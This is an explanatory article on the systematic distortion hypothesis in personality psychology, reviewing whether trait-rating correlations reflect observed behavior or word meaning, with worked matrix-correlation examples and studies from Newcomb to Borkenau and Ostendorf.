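# The Systematic Distortion Hypothesis: Do Trait Ratings Reflect Behavior or the Meaning of Words?

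## What the hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

When people rate others on many traits, the scores form clusters. For example, people rated as highly talkative are usually rated as highly sociable too. According to the systematic distortion hypothesis, these clusters come largely from the raters, who remember behavior imperfectly and substitute similarity in word meaning for memory of which behaviors occurred together. Psychologists have generally treated the clusters instead as facts about the people being rated. The American anthropologist Roy D'Andrade published the core idea in 1965, and Richard Shweder, also an anthropologist, later developed it with him.

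Much of what psychologists believe about the structure of personality depends on whether trait ratings reflect behavior or the meaning of words. The best-known scheme, the Big Five, divides personality into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (or openness to experience). Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, traces its support to studies that take the personality words of a language and look for the few dimensions underlying their use. Because these studies start with words, their dimensions might describe the vocabulary rather than the people.

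### From a table of ratings to factors

A rating study begins with a table with a row for each subject and a column for each trait. Each cell holds a trait rating, the score a rater gives a subject on a trait word or statement, usually based on an overall impression. In this invented example, one rater scored five acquaintances on each trait from 1 to 5.

| Subject | Talkative | Sociable | Adventurous | Punctual |
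|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dora | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Eve | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Any two columns have a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the same subjects score high on both traits. Here, "talkative" and "sociable" correlate at 0.80, and "talkative" and "punctual" correlate at 0.20. Four traits make six pairs (*k* traits make *k*(*k* − 1)/2). The table of all these correlations is called the correlation matrix.

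Factor analysis then reduces the matrix to dimensions called factors, each summarizing a group of traits that vary together. In its simplest version, principal components, one dimension accounts for about 64% of the variation in the example. "Talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" correlate with that dimension at 0.95, 0.91 and 0.89, and "punctual" at 0.13. A psychologist would probably call this dimension extraversion.

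This arithmetic would produce the same factor whether these five people really behaved this way or the rater had remembered little except how much each of them talks and had guessed the rest.

### Three matrices and how to compare them

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need two further matrices for the same traits. One holds correlations in coded behavior. Observers count, time or score specific acts as they happen, and researchers correlate these records across subjects. The other holds semantic similarity, or how close each pair of words is in meaning. *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) describes the usual design, in which the observers who record the behavior later rate the same individuals from memory, and people also judge how similar the behavior categories are to each other. Every pair of traits has an entry in all three matrices.

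A matrix correlation measures how similar two such patterns are. It is an ordinary correlation, except that the cases are pairs of traits instead of people. The ratings column below comes from the five acquaintances. The other two columns are again invented.

| Pair | Remembered ratings | Coded behavior | Judged similarity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative, sociable | 0.80 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Talkative, adventurous | 0.80 | −0.10 | 4 |
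| Sociable, adventurous | 0.70 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Talkative, punctual | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Sociable, punctual | −0.20 | −0.10 | 2 |
| Adventurous, punctual | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

To correlate the ratings with the similarities, we first subtract each set's average from its values. The similarities average 3, so their deviations are 3, 1, 1, −2, −1 and −2. The ratings average about 0.417, so their deviations are 0.383, 0.383, 0.283, −0.217, −0.617 and −0.217. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 3.3. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the similarities and 0.848 for the ratings, so the matrix correlation is 3.3 / √(20 × 0.848), or 0.80. The same steps give 0.23 for ratings against coded behavior and 0.12 for coded behavior against similarity.

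So the ratings made from memory match the similarities in meaning between the words much more closely than they match the coded behavior. The hypothesis predicts this result, and Shweder and D'Andrade reported a similar one from seven studies. If raters simply remembered what they saw, their ratings would resemble the coded behavior most. All three matrices could also agree, because words for acts that do tend to occur in the same people may well have come to have similar meanings. In that case, a close match between ratings and meaning would not be a sign of error.

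A matrix correlation compares patterns and ignores levels. Adding 0.3 to every entry in the behavior column would leave the 0.23 unchanged, although the behaviors would then correlate far more strongly with each other. The usual significance test can also mislead, because each trait appears in several pairs and so the entries are not independent.

The behavior matrix also depends on language more than it appears to. Romer and Revelle treat behavior as mere physical movement until an observer labels it. To record "giving praise", an observer has to decide that a smile, a kind remark or a pat on the back fits those words. How observers make and record that decision became a main point of dispute.

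### Mistaking likeness for co-occurrence

D'Andrade opened his 1965 essay, "Trait Psychology and Componential Analysis", by warning that scientists easily confuse "propositions about the world with propositions about language". In his memoir *Roy G. D'Andrade*, Shweder (2020) recalls finding the essay in 1968 and drawing from it his research agenda for the next ten years, including his doctoral thesis. He pursued its implications during fifteen months of fieldwork in India, and the two began working together after he returned. In 1980 they published a chapter titled "The Systematic Distortion Hypothesis".

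In the mechanism they proposed, a psychologist asks someone to recall how a person behaves and to answer in broad trait terms. The question is which behaviors go together, for example whether people who talk a lot also take risks. The respondent has no count of such behavior to consult, but easily recalls that "talkative" and "adventurous" both suggest an outgoing person, and answers the question about behavior from that similarity in meaning. D'Andrade's example was "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable", which on his account English speakers combine into extraversion primarily because the words have similar meanings.

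Shweder's papers of 1975 and 1977 treated this as one case of a more general confusion. In a passage that Romer and Revelle quote, he wrote that ordinary adults confuse "propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood". He compared the habit to magical thinking among the Azande of central Africa, who treated ringworm with fowl excrement because the two resemble each other. He attributed the confusion both to raters having more observations than they can remember and to their lacking a working concept of correlation. Shorter observation periods or written notes should largely prevent the errors if overload is the only cause, but people who have no grasp of correlation will make them even with the record in front of them.

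Psychologists already used the term "implicit personality theory" for a rater's beliefs, true or false, about which traits go together. The term covers more than similarity in meaning, such as that between "sociable" and "outgoing". It also includes beliefs about people, such as the belief that sociable people are adventurous, which could be correct. D'Andrade and Shweder added the claim that many such beliefs come from resemblance between words rather than from experience with people.

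Their argument fitted with a 1968 critique by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who stressed how weakly the supposed signs of a single trait correlate in actual behavior. Shweder gives the example of dependency in children. Direct observation showed that children who seek help from a teacher are not typically the ones who seek attention or physical nearness. Yet when psychologists collect remembered ratings of the same three behaviors, the correlations are rather high. D'Andrade's hypothesis offered a reason for this difference.

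### A weak claim and a strong one

The systematic distortion hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that ratings made from memory shift toward similarities in word meaning and away from what the rater observed. The strong version is that trait clusters are mostly fiction, because the behaviors they supposedly summarize hardly correlate at all. Shweder attributes the strong version to D'Andrade's first essay, which he summarizes as claiming that global trait typologies were "more fictive than real". If that were true, Shweder says, physical risk-takers would not typically take social or intellectual risks, and people who are unusually anxious in an airplane would not typically be unusually anxious in a dentist's chair.

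The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. Suppose that talking and seeking company correlate at 0.30 in behavior but at 0.60 in ratings made from memory. The raters have then exaggerated a real cluster. To establish the strong claim, a researcher has to show that the correlation in behavior is close to zero. A low correlation in the data is not enough to show this unless behavior was recorded reliably, because poor measurement also lowers correlations. If two behaviors truly correlate at 0.50 but each count has a reliability of only 0.40 (the share of its variation that is not random noise), the expected correlation between the counts is 0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.40), or 0.20.

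The weak claim may also need narrowing. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, object that the hypothesis treats all descriptive words alike. They distinguish behavior terms, typically verbs, from trait terms, typically adjectives, and propose that similarity of meaning does not affect the behavior terms.

Both claims are compatible with stable differences between individuals. If Ann talks more than Eve at every dinner for ten years, that is a stable difference within one column of the table. The dispute is about whether the columns are related, for example whether knowing that Ann talks more helps predict that she will also travel alone or start conversations with strangers. Romer and Revelle, who reject the hypothesis, also note that Shweder and D'Andrade accepted stable patterns of individual differences and doubted only that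 these patterns are organized as broad traits.

### Six reasons why two judgments correlate

Similarity of meaning is one of several reasons ratings can correlate. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede et al., 2025) lists six sources of correlation, the last being any mixture of the other five. The examples in the table come from that paper. The right-hand column uses the narrow sense of systematic distortion, in which remembered correlations shift toward similarity of meaning and away from what the rater observed.

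| Source of the correlation | Example | Systematic distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause in the subject | A brain injury brings on both headache and dizziness | No |
| One characteristic causes another | A person who gets into fights easily loses jobs more often | No |
| Shared meaning | "Punctual" and "reliable" both refer partly to how late someone comes to appointments | Only where the rater goes beyond the observations |
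| The rater's attitude | Raters who like a person find that person more joyful and less jealous | No, though it is a bias |
| Response style | Some raters tend to agree with any statement | No, though it is a bias |
| A mixture | "Joyful" and "jealous" reflect real differences in smiling and criticizing, plus liking, plus a habit of agreeing | In part, if meaning has filled gaps |

Trait ratings can correlate because the trait words share meaning, which Leising and colleagues express as a product of weights. If lateness determines judgments of "punctual" with a weight of 0.8 and judgments of "reliable" with a weight of 0.6, the two judgments will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 even when every rater is perfectly accurate, because both words partly describe the same behavior. A psychologist would be mistaken to take this correlation as proof that two separate tendencies occur together. But "reliable"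 also covers other conduct, such as returning borrowed things on time. A rater who has seen only the lateness, and concludes from it that the person keeps borrowed books too long, has substituted meaning for observation. That is distortion in D'Andrade and Shweder's sense, and it looks the same in a table of ratings as the correlation that accurate raters produce.

Attitudes are also hard to separate from meaning, because words with similar meanings are usually similarly flattering. Saucier notes that when researchers extract a single factor from trait words, it consistently contrasts desirable with undesirable qualities. Leising and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the two influences. Pettersson and co-workers had participants rate themselves on 30 sets of four items, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" and "overbearing" are close in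 content, but only "assertive" is a compliment. The general factor in the answers grouped the flattering items together even when their contents were opposed. Meaning alone would have grouped the items by content instead, so liking (here, of oneself) must have its own influence. An attitude can also start from a real feature of the person. A symmetrical face may make raters like someone, and then judge that person both more attractive and more intelligent.

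A response style, such as a habit of agreeing, creates correlations between traits only when raters differ in it. If one person scores everybody, as in the table of five acquaintances, the habit raises all the scores alike and creates no correlation. If each subject has a different rater, the raters who tend to agree give their own subjects higher scores on every trait, so all pairs of traits correlate more positively, whatever the words mean.

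One way to gauge how much of a correlation comes from the rater is to compare different raters of the same person. In a joint analysis of 45 samples by Chang and co-workers, reported by Leising and colleagues, ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 on average when one informant supplied both, and at 0.04 when each came from a different informant. Most of the shared variation therefore came from the individual rater. But the comparison does not remove the effect of beliefs that all raters share. If one informant hears Ann talking and infers that she is sociable, while another hears her and rates her talkative, their scores will correlate across the two traits even though neither has seen her seek company.

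Animals and language models help test the hypothesis because they change the relation between rater and subject. Humans usually rate the animals, and a monkey or a dog does not know the trait words, so any influence of the vocabulary must come from the human. The animal's behavior can still be counted. A language model that answers a personality questionnaire about itself is both rater and subject. Human self-ratings have the same form, and Leising and colleagues treat them as a special case of one party judging another. But a model learns from human text, which is full of relations among trait words, so its answers to similar items could correlate because the items are similar, even if its behavior on tasks shows no matching pattern. Testing this requires a record of the model's behavior separate from its answers, as it does with people.

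## Memory ratings compared with behavior recorded on the spot

### Thirty boys at a summer camp

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb published an early comparison of this kind in 1931, based on boys at a summer camp. Observers recorded the boys' behavior using a list of extraverted and introverted behaviors, and raters later scored the boys on the same behaviors on a five-point scale. Romer and Revelle reprint the correlations among five of the behaviors for 30 boys. Five of the ten pairs appear below.

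| Pair of behaviors | Recorded at the time | Rated later |
|---|---|---|
| Tells of his exploits; loud delight or disapproval | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Chats with counselors; talks a lot at table | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Tells of his exploits; how he spends the quiet hour | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loud delight or disapproval; talks a lot at table | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Loud delight or disapproval; how he spends the quiet hour | −0.14 | 0.88 |

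Across all ten pairs, the correlations average 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings. The patterns do not match either, since a matrix correlation calculated from the ten printed pairs is almost exactly zero. Boys who were loud in their delight were hardly more likely than others to talk a lot at the table, yet the raters treated the two behaviors as nearly the same. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Romer and Revelle took these five behaviors from a paper by Shweder, who may have picked a sharp contrast. Every pair also correlated above 0.60 in the ratings, which left little variation for the records to match.

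For single behaviors, Newcomb's ratings correlated with the recorded frequencies at 0.41 on average. The raters could therefore tell roughly which boys talked a lot at meals and which were loud, but they greatly overestimated how often these were the same boys.

Newcomb drew a harsher conclusion from the agreement between raters. For behaviors that many raters had seen, such as lying around, the reliability between raters was 0.71. For behaviors that only one rater or none had seen, such as making the bed, it was still 0.64. He reasoned that if guesses agree this well, agreement does not guarantee that the other ratings are valid. Romer and Revelle reply that the guesses may have been sensible. If boys are fairly consistent, a rater who knows that a boy is tidy at the table can reasonably expect him to make his bed. Newcomb published no data showing whether the guesses were right, and agreement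 alone cannot show this because the raters may share a false belief. This problem is greater for ratings of strangers.

### Averages from seven studies

In 1979 Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed a comparison of all three matrices. On average, the matrix correlation was 0.75 between memory ratings and meaning, 0.26 between coded behavior and meaning, and 0.25 between memory ratings and coded behavior. Correlations between individual behaviors were weak in the on-the-spot records, often near zero, and stronger in the memory ratings.

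These averages permit a further calculation, which is not in their review. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things match once a third is held constant. For memory and meaning, with behavior held constant, one subtracts the product of the other two correlations and rescales:

(0.75 − 0.25 × 0.26) / √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.26²)) ≈ 0.73

The same formula gives (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.26) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.26²)), or about 0.09, for the correlation between memory and behavior with meaning held constant. If these figures are taken at face value, the behavior that observers recorded accounts for almost none of the match between memory and meaning, and it explains almost nothing in the ratings beyond what meaning already explains.

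The figures are only an illustration, because a partial correlation calculated from averages can differ widely from the partial correlations of the individual studies. Suppose there were two studies, both with a correlation of 0.75 between memory and meaning. In one, memory and behavior correlate at 0.50, and behavior and meaning at zero. In the other, memory and behavior correlate at zero, and behavior and meaning at 0.52. The averages are the same as in the review, so the partial correlation between memory and behavior calculated from them is again 0.09. The partial correlations within the two studies would be 0.76 and −0.69. Without the seven sets of correlations, nobody can tell how far the real studies differed in this way.

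Random error in the behavior records, a more obvious worry, would not change the results much. If the behavior matrix had a reliability of only 0.40, correcting for that would lower the 0.73 to about 0.70 and raise the 0.09 to about 0.14. Anyone who wants to defend the raters has to find a systematic fault in the records, one that would persist however carefully the observers worked. Romer and Revelle believed they had found one.

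### One act, one category

The psychologists Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne objected in 1979 that counting behaviors is not enough to measure complex psychological concepts. They noted that how a researcher defines each behavior affects how strongly it will correlate with the others. They also complained, as Semin and Greenslade report, that Shweder and D'Andrade used the idea of similarity in meaning without working out what it was. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that the point about counting was "true but beside the point". They wanted to know whether memory distorts, not to design a personality test, so they needed a record simple and direct enough to serve as the standard.

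Romer and Revelle's 1984 reply concerns that simple record. Observers usually work by identification coding: they enter each act under the one category that fits it best, which scores 1 while every other category scores 0. If a coach tells a child "well done, keep going", the remark is both praise and encouragement, but an observer who records it as praise has to give encouragement a zero. Counting such acts under only one category lowers the correlation between categories with similar meanings. The later ratings have no such restriction, so a rater can give the coach high scores for both praise and encouragement.

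The alternative is scaled coding, in which the observer scores each act on every category in the list. Romer and Revelle compared the two schemes using the psychologist Jerry Wiggins's "circumplex" model, which arranges eight interpersonal traits in a circle. One axis runs from dominant to submissive and the other from warm to cold. In order around the circle, the traits are dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. The correlation between two traits depends only on their distance around the circle, ranging from 0.71 for neighbors to −1 for opposites.

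Suppose eight people each show a different one of the eight traits, and nobody makes an error. Under identification coding, each column of the table contains one 1 and seven 0s, and any two columns correlate at −1/7, or −0.14. Under scaled coding, Romer and Revelle give 2 to the trait a person shows, 1 to its two neighbors, and so on down to −2 for its opposite.

| Distance on the circle | Example | Wiggins's model | Identification coding | Scaled coding |
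|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Dominant, extraverted | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Two steps | Dominant, warm | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Three steps | Dominant, unassuming | −0.71 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Opposites | Dominant, submissive | −1.00 | −0.14 | −1.00 |

Identification coding removes the circular arrangement of the traits. It makes dominance no closer to extraversion than to submission, although the observers made no mistakes. With more categories in the list, all the correlations would move toward zero. Shweder and D'Andrade found roughly this pattern in behavior records and took it as evidence that traits do not cohere.

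Longer observation would remove this bias only if people showed no consistency at all. Otherwise, more records make the counts more reliable but preserve the bias.

Newcomb's observers worked this way, entering one behavior at a time. Romer and Revelle also apply the argument to Shweder and D'Andrade's 1980 study, where it is weaker. Three observers coded a video of four family members for categories of everyday talk such as agreeing, praising and advising, then rated the four from memory on a seven-point scale. Across 11 categories, the matrix correlation between records and ratings was 0.22. "Advise" and "suggest" correlated at 0.00 in the records and 0.51 in the ratings. Over ten pairs of similar categories, the average correlation was −0.17 in the records and 0.31 in the ratings, and all ten pairs correlated more highly in the ratings.

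The observers in the family study could enter an act under more than one category. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers seldom did, because similar categories should otherwise have correlated positively. They also count 23 correlations below −0.30 among the 55 in the records, which they take as further evidence that entering an act under one category made observers less likely to enter it under another.

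But four people are too few to support that inference. The study used Kendall's tau, which compares how two behaviors rank the same people. Four people have only 24 possible orders, and nine of those produce a tau of −0.33 or lower. Unrelated behaviors would therefore yield about 21 such values in 55 (assuming no ties), close to the 23 in the records. The strong negative correlations may be due entirely to chance. The low match of 0.22 between records and ratings is also weak evidence about the observers' memories, because records this noisy could hardly match anything well.

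### Eight observers and 32 descriptions

Romer and Revelle ran an experiment with eight graduate students in psychology to show that the coding scheme alone could produce the usual evidence for distortion. The "behavior" was 32 sentences on a screen about eight fictional men. A computer assigned each man one of the eight traits in Wiggins's circle and described him with four adjectives for that trait. A dominant man was "self-confident", "domineering", "assertive" and "firm", in sentences such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting".

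Early trials had shown that the memory task was hard, so the students learned the eight names first. Four of the students then used identification coding, choosing the trait that best described each sentence. The other four used scaled coding, scoring every sentence from 1 to 7 on all eight traits. Immediately after the last sentence, all eight students rated each man on each trait from memory.

The coding was about equally consistent in both groups, with average reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.91. Both groups also forgot a good deal. Students' immediate and remembered scores correlated on average at 0.50 under identification coding and 0.56 under scaled coding. However, the matrix correlations differed greatly between the groups. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the averages above them.

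| Matrices compared | Identification coding | Scaled coding |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ratings and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate coding and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate coding and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Memory and meaning, coding held constant | 0.60 | −0.055 |
| Memory and coding, meaning held constant | 0.27 | 0.85 |

In the identification column, as in Shweder and D'Andrade's review, memory ratings correlate more strongly with meaning than with the record. In the scaled column, meaning influences the immediate coding as much as it does the memory ratings, and memory and meaning are no longer correlated once the coding is held constant. Romer and Revelle also calculated that if meaning affects memory only through the original coding, the correlation between memory and meaning should be about 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65, which is close to the 0.63 they obtained.

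They concluded that observers already use the meanings of words when deciding what they are seeing, and later remember the result. On this account, memory adds no distortion, and the record is at fault because it leaves out most of what the observers noticed.

### Does scaled coding remove a bias or move it?

The experiment establishes that a coding scheme can create the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had attributed to memory. It is much weaker evidence that memory did not cause the pattern in the earlier studies. Each condition had only four observers. The partial correlation between memory and meaning ranges from about −0.3 to 0.3 when calculated separately for each of the four scaled observers, so the near-zero figure is an average of quite different results. The fictional men were also far more consistent than real people, since each displayed a single trait on every occasion.

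The use of trait adjectives is a more serious limitation. A student who scores "Rick was self-confident" for dominance is judging how close "self-confident" is in meaning to "dominant", without observing anyone's behavior. This is almost the same task as the similarity judgments that supply the meaning matrix, so a strong correlation between scaled coding and meaning was close to guaranteed. Romer and Revelle call the descriptions a helpful shortcut and argue that real behavior would have made both kinds of coding less reliable, without favoring either. But real behavior would also have allowed the coding to differ from the meanings of the words, and a test of distortion needs that possibility.

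One of the four scaled observers, a student, gave memory ratings that had almost no relation to the original scores for the same men (a correlation of 0.11). Yet the correlations among traits in the two sets of scores matched at 0.92. The student had largely forgotten which man was which, so memory of the men can hardly have produced that match. Applying the same understanding of the trait words at the screen and again afterwards would easily produce it. The hypothesis predicts this result when memory fails.

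The partial correlation of −0.055 does not rule this out, even though it holds meaning's influence on the coding constant. The meaning matrix in the experiment was Wiggins's theoretical circle, and the observers never judged how similar the words were. If a student's own sense of "arrogant" differs somewhat from Wiggins's, it will shape both the coding and the memory ratings. The two will then agree with each other better than either agrees with the circle, whether or not the student remembers the men.

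Scaled coding credits an act under every word that truly covers it. Romer and Revelle are right about this, because the coach's remark was both praise and encouragement, and a record of only one is incomplete. But scaled coding also lets observers score what they infer. Someone who hears the coach's remark may mark him as patient too, without having seen any patience. Both kinds of scoring raise the correlations between similar categories, and a reader can't tell them apart from the finished table. Romer and Revelle treat the effect of meaning at this stage as a matter of definition, which can't be wrong unless the observer misperceives the act. Elsewhere in the same article, they accept that observers sometimes distort as they watch, for instance when they belong to a group in conflict with the people they are watching.

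They also describe a better procedure, which they regard as perhaps utopian. Each category would have its own observer, who would trace its strength continuously on a moving roll of paper. An observer who records only praise cannot let an impression of praise affect the score for patience. A remark that is both praise and encouragement would still count for both, because two people would score it independently. Their experiment used the scaling from this design but had the same observer score all the categories, so the categories were not scored independently.

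Even perfect scaled coding would not settle the strong version of the hypothesis. Dominance and extraversion share some acts, as "punctual" and "reliable" do, so a correlation between them does not show that men who speak assertively also go to more parties. Measurements can be correlated even when the concepts are independent. The taller windows on a street may well be the wider ones, and only measurement can show it. Romer and Revelle therefore weaken their own argument when they compare raters to scientists who measure the two sides of many rectangles and expect to find them unrelated because length and width are independent concepts. To learn whether distinct behaviors go together in the same individuals, a researcher needs categories that share no acts, such as minutes spent talking and number of visits made. Several coding studies of animals come closer to this.

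### Verbs and adjectives

Semin and Greenslade pointed out in 1985 that most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from studies that used trait adjectives, or adjectives mixed with verbs. In their view, people can use memory of events to rate how often someone did what a verb such as "smoke" or "laugh" describes, but they have to interpret behavior to rate an adjective such as "dishonest". Their example is a person who takes caviar from a supermarket shelf, puts it in a bag and leaves without paying. An observer who learns that this person owns the shop will no longer call the act dishonest, but will still use the same verbs to describe it. A person can also agree and disagree within one conversation, while "honest" and "dishonest" exclude each other by their meaning.

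They tested the idea with 255 students at the University of Mannheim. Thirty judged the similarity in meaning of all 120 pairs of 16 terms. The other 225 each imagined a typical extravert, a typical introvert or just "a person" in one of five settings (a seminar, a pub, an ice hockey match, a demonstration, or everyday life in general). Each of the 15 combinations had 15 students. They estimated how often the imagined person would do each of ten things, such as joke, smoke, tease and dominate, and how well six adjectives, such as "reserved", "lively" and "sensitive", would apply.

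For each combination, Semin and Greenslade correlated the answers across the 15 students and compared the resulting matrix with the similarities in meaning. The match averaged 0.83 for adjectives (ranging from 0.36 to 0.94 across the 15 combinations) and 0.24 for verbs (−0.04 to 0.52). Eight of the ten verbs scored differently in different settings, but the adjectives as a group did not differ reliably between settings. For example, the students expected much more smoking in a pub than in a seminar, but did not expect a lively person to be much less lively in a seminar.

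The contrast is large, but the study cannot show that people accurately remember the behavior that verbs describe. The people were imagined, so the students had no behavior to remember and the study had no behavior matrix. Its correlations come from differences in how students pictured the same described person. The choice of terms may also have widened the gap. The six adjectives have a clear structure of meaning, with "reserved" opposite to "lively" and "talkative", while "smoke", "criticize" and "get excited" have much less in common.

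Some of the verbs are also less neutral than the theory requires. "Dominate" and "show off" interpret an act almost as much as an adjective would. Semin and Fiedler later proposed a finer scale of descriptions, which they illustrated with "A is talking to B", "A is helping B", "A likes B" and "B is an extraverted person". They regarded only the first as a neutral description of an action.

More direct evidence came from a video study that Semin and Greenslade completed in 1984 but had not published when the article appeared. They report that memory ratings of a real episode, made only with behavior verbs, correlated highly with the recorded behavior and negligibly with similarity in meaning. Shweder and D'Andrade had found the opposite in their family video study. Semin and Greenslade give no figures, so readers cannot judge how much weight their result deserves against the earlier one.

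### Forty-eight men in discussion

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1987), in *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies*, tested Romer and Revelle's argument on real behavior, with different people doing the coding and the remembering. They filmed eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each discussion to the end and then estimated how often each man had shown each of 16 kinds of behavior. Four other judges coded every act as soon as they had seen it. Two of them assigned each act to exactly one category (identification coding), and the other two rated how typical it was of each of the 16 categories (a form of scaled coding).

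The correlations among the remembered frequencies matched those among the scaled codes substantially better than those among the identification codes. Borkenau and Ostendorf called their explanation the "systematic overlap hypothesis". It holds that memory ratings have the structure they do because one act often belongs to several categories, and observers correctly remember it under all of them. Different judges did the remembering and the coding, so a private understanding of the words cannot explain the match, although it can for Romer and Revelle's students. A shared understanding could still explain it, because all the judges knew what the categories meant, and judges who rate each act on all 16 can make the same inferences as judges who look back on the whole discussion.

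*Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987) applied the same three methods to filmed discussions by eight groups with 48 members in all, but it compared the factors extracted from each matrix instead of the matrices themselves. This time the memory estimates agreed best with identification coding, not scaled coding. If overlap between categories were the whole explanation, scaled coding should have agreed best in both comparisons. Factors summarize a matrix and discard some of its detail, so both results can be correct, but the advantage of scaled coding evidently depends on how one defines a match.

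Borkenau and Ostendorf also used the same discussions to test implicit personality theories. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987), they had judges estimate how likely a person who shows one behavior is to show another. These estimates closely matched the correlations in both the remembered frequencies and the codes made on the spot. But the judges systematically failed to take proper account of how common each behavior was, although they knew which ones were common. The chance that a man who interrupts will also tell jokes, for example, depends partly on how common joking is. This error hardly matters for the structure of ratings, because a correlation does not depend on how common each behavior is.

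Similarity in meaning may itself reflect which behaviors actually occur together. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, tested this with 21 pairs of behaviors whose correlations earlier researchers had published from observation. One pair was how neatly a student keeps a desk and how thoroughly the student takes notes in class. Sixty students who knew nothing of the observations judged only how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. Their average judgments correlated with the observed relationships at 0.86 for conscientiousness, 0.68 for friendliness and 0.61 for extraversion. The extraversion observations came from Newcomb's study of boys.

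These figures are far above the average of 0.26 in Shweder and D'Andrade's review. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of pairs. The researchers who assembled them picked only seven for each trait, ranging from almost unrelated (−0.01) to strongly related (0.73). This spread makes a high correlation easier to obtain than if every possible pair were used. The result still contradicts the idea that similarity in meaning is generally a poor guide to behavior. It also challenges the view that raters are good observers, since the students matched the records without having seen anybody.

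### When memory adds distortion

Romer and Revelle did not claim that distortion never happens. They mentioned a finding by the psychologists Jeffrey Berman and David Kenny that raters' assumptions can bias the correlations between traits, and suggested averaging over several observers as a remedy. When Block made a similar suggestion, Berman and Kenny (1977), in *Correlational bias*, considered his confidence in averaged ratings unwarranted. Averaging removes errors that differ between observers, but not a belief that all of them share.

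The experiments in *Inferring interpersonal traits from behavior* (1993) help explain when memory adds to the distortion in trait ratings. Participants learned about each person through acts that all referred to the same one of six traits, then rated that person on trait terms. When they rated a single person immediately after learning about the acts, their ratings closely followed how typical those acts were of each trait. When they had to keep several people in memory, their ratings instead followed the relations among the trait concepts.

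This supports the weak version of the hypothesis in a way that Romer and Revelle's data could not, because ratings shifted toward the meaning of the words when participants had more to remember. It favors Shweder's explanation that memory is overloaded over his other explanation, that people lack a concept of correlation, since the ratings followed the acts when participants had only one person in mind. A teacher who rates thirty pupils at the end of a term has much more to remember.

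## Ratings of people and animals the rater does not know

Raters who have only just met someone have hardly any behavior to remember. If their ratings still form the usual factors, the factors can arise with little or no evidence of how the subjects behave. Several researchers have therefore studied ratings by strangers, first of people and later of animals.

### Five factors from people who had not spoken

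The best-known study of this kind is *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?* (1966), by the psychologists Frank Passini and Warren Norman. They put students who did not know each other in small groups for a few minutes, without conversation, and asked them to rate each other on 20 traits. Norman had already found five factors, close to today's Big Five, when students who knew each other well rated each other on the same traits. The strangers' ratings produced very similar factors.

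Earlier US Air Force research had also suggested that the factor structure of ratings depends little on how well raters know their subjects. The same five factors recurred in eight samples rated on 35 traits, although some raters had known their subjects for three days and others for more than a year. The raters ranged from people with no psychological training to experienced clinical psychologists and psychiatrists.

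Passini and Norman's students could see each other's faces, clothes and posture, which gave them some information. Someone in a carefully ironed shirt may be more orderly than average. But the students could hardly have gathered separate evidence about 20 traits in a few silent minutes. More likely, each student formed a few impressions and filled in the remaining ratings from beliefs about which traits go together.

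Photographs of faces give raters even less information. *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces* draws on 120 British participants who judged 500 photographs of White faces. A separate group judged how similar trait words, such as "friendly" and "nice", were in meaning. The researchers merged opposites such as "old" and "young", which left 12 traits and 66 pairs. The judged similarities predicted which impressions went together, although the participants had never seen how any of these people behaved. The participants may still have read the faces correctly, since a smile is a reason to call a face both friendly and nice.

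### Which traits go together, and who has them

Ratings can show the right correlations between traits and still be wrong about every person rated. For example, someone might guess how many bedrooms and bathrooms there are in each of twenty houses she has never seen. She knows that houses with more bedrooms usually have more bathrooms, so her guesses for the two will correlate, much as the true numbers do, even if she is wrong about every house.

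The same separation appears in a simple model of trait ratings. Suppose a rater forms one impression of how outgoing each person is, and derives the ratings of "talkative" and "sociable" from it with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. That rater's scores for the two traits then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a second rater works the same way, the two raters' scores for "talkative" correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their impressions of the same people.

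| Raters (invented figures) | *r* | "Talkative" with "sociable", one rater | "Talkative", two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Slightly acquainted | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Well acquainted | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In *Raters, Ratees, and Randomness in Personality Structure* (1966), Norman and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared groups whose members had known each other for different lengths of time. The factors were similar across the groups, but raters who knew their subjects better agreed more closely about where each person stood on those factors.

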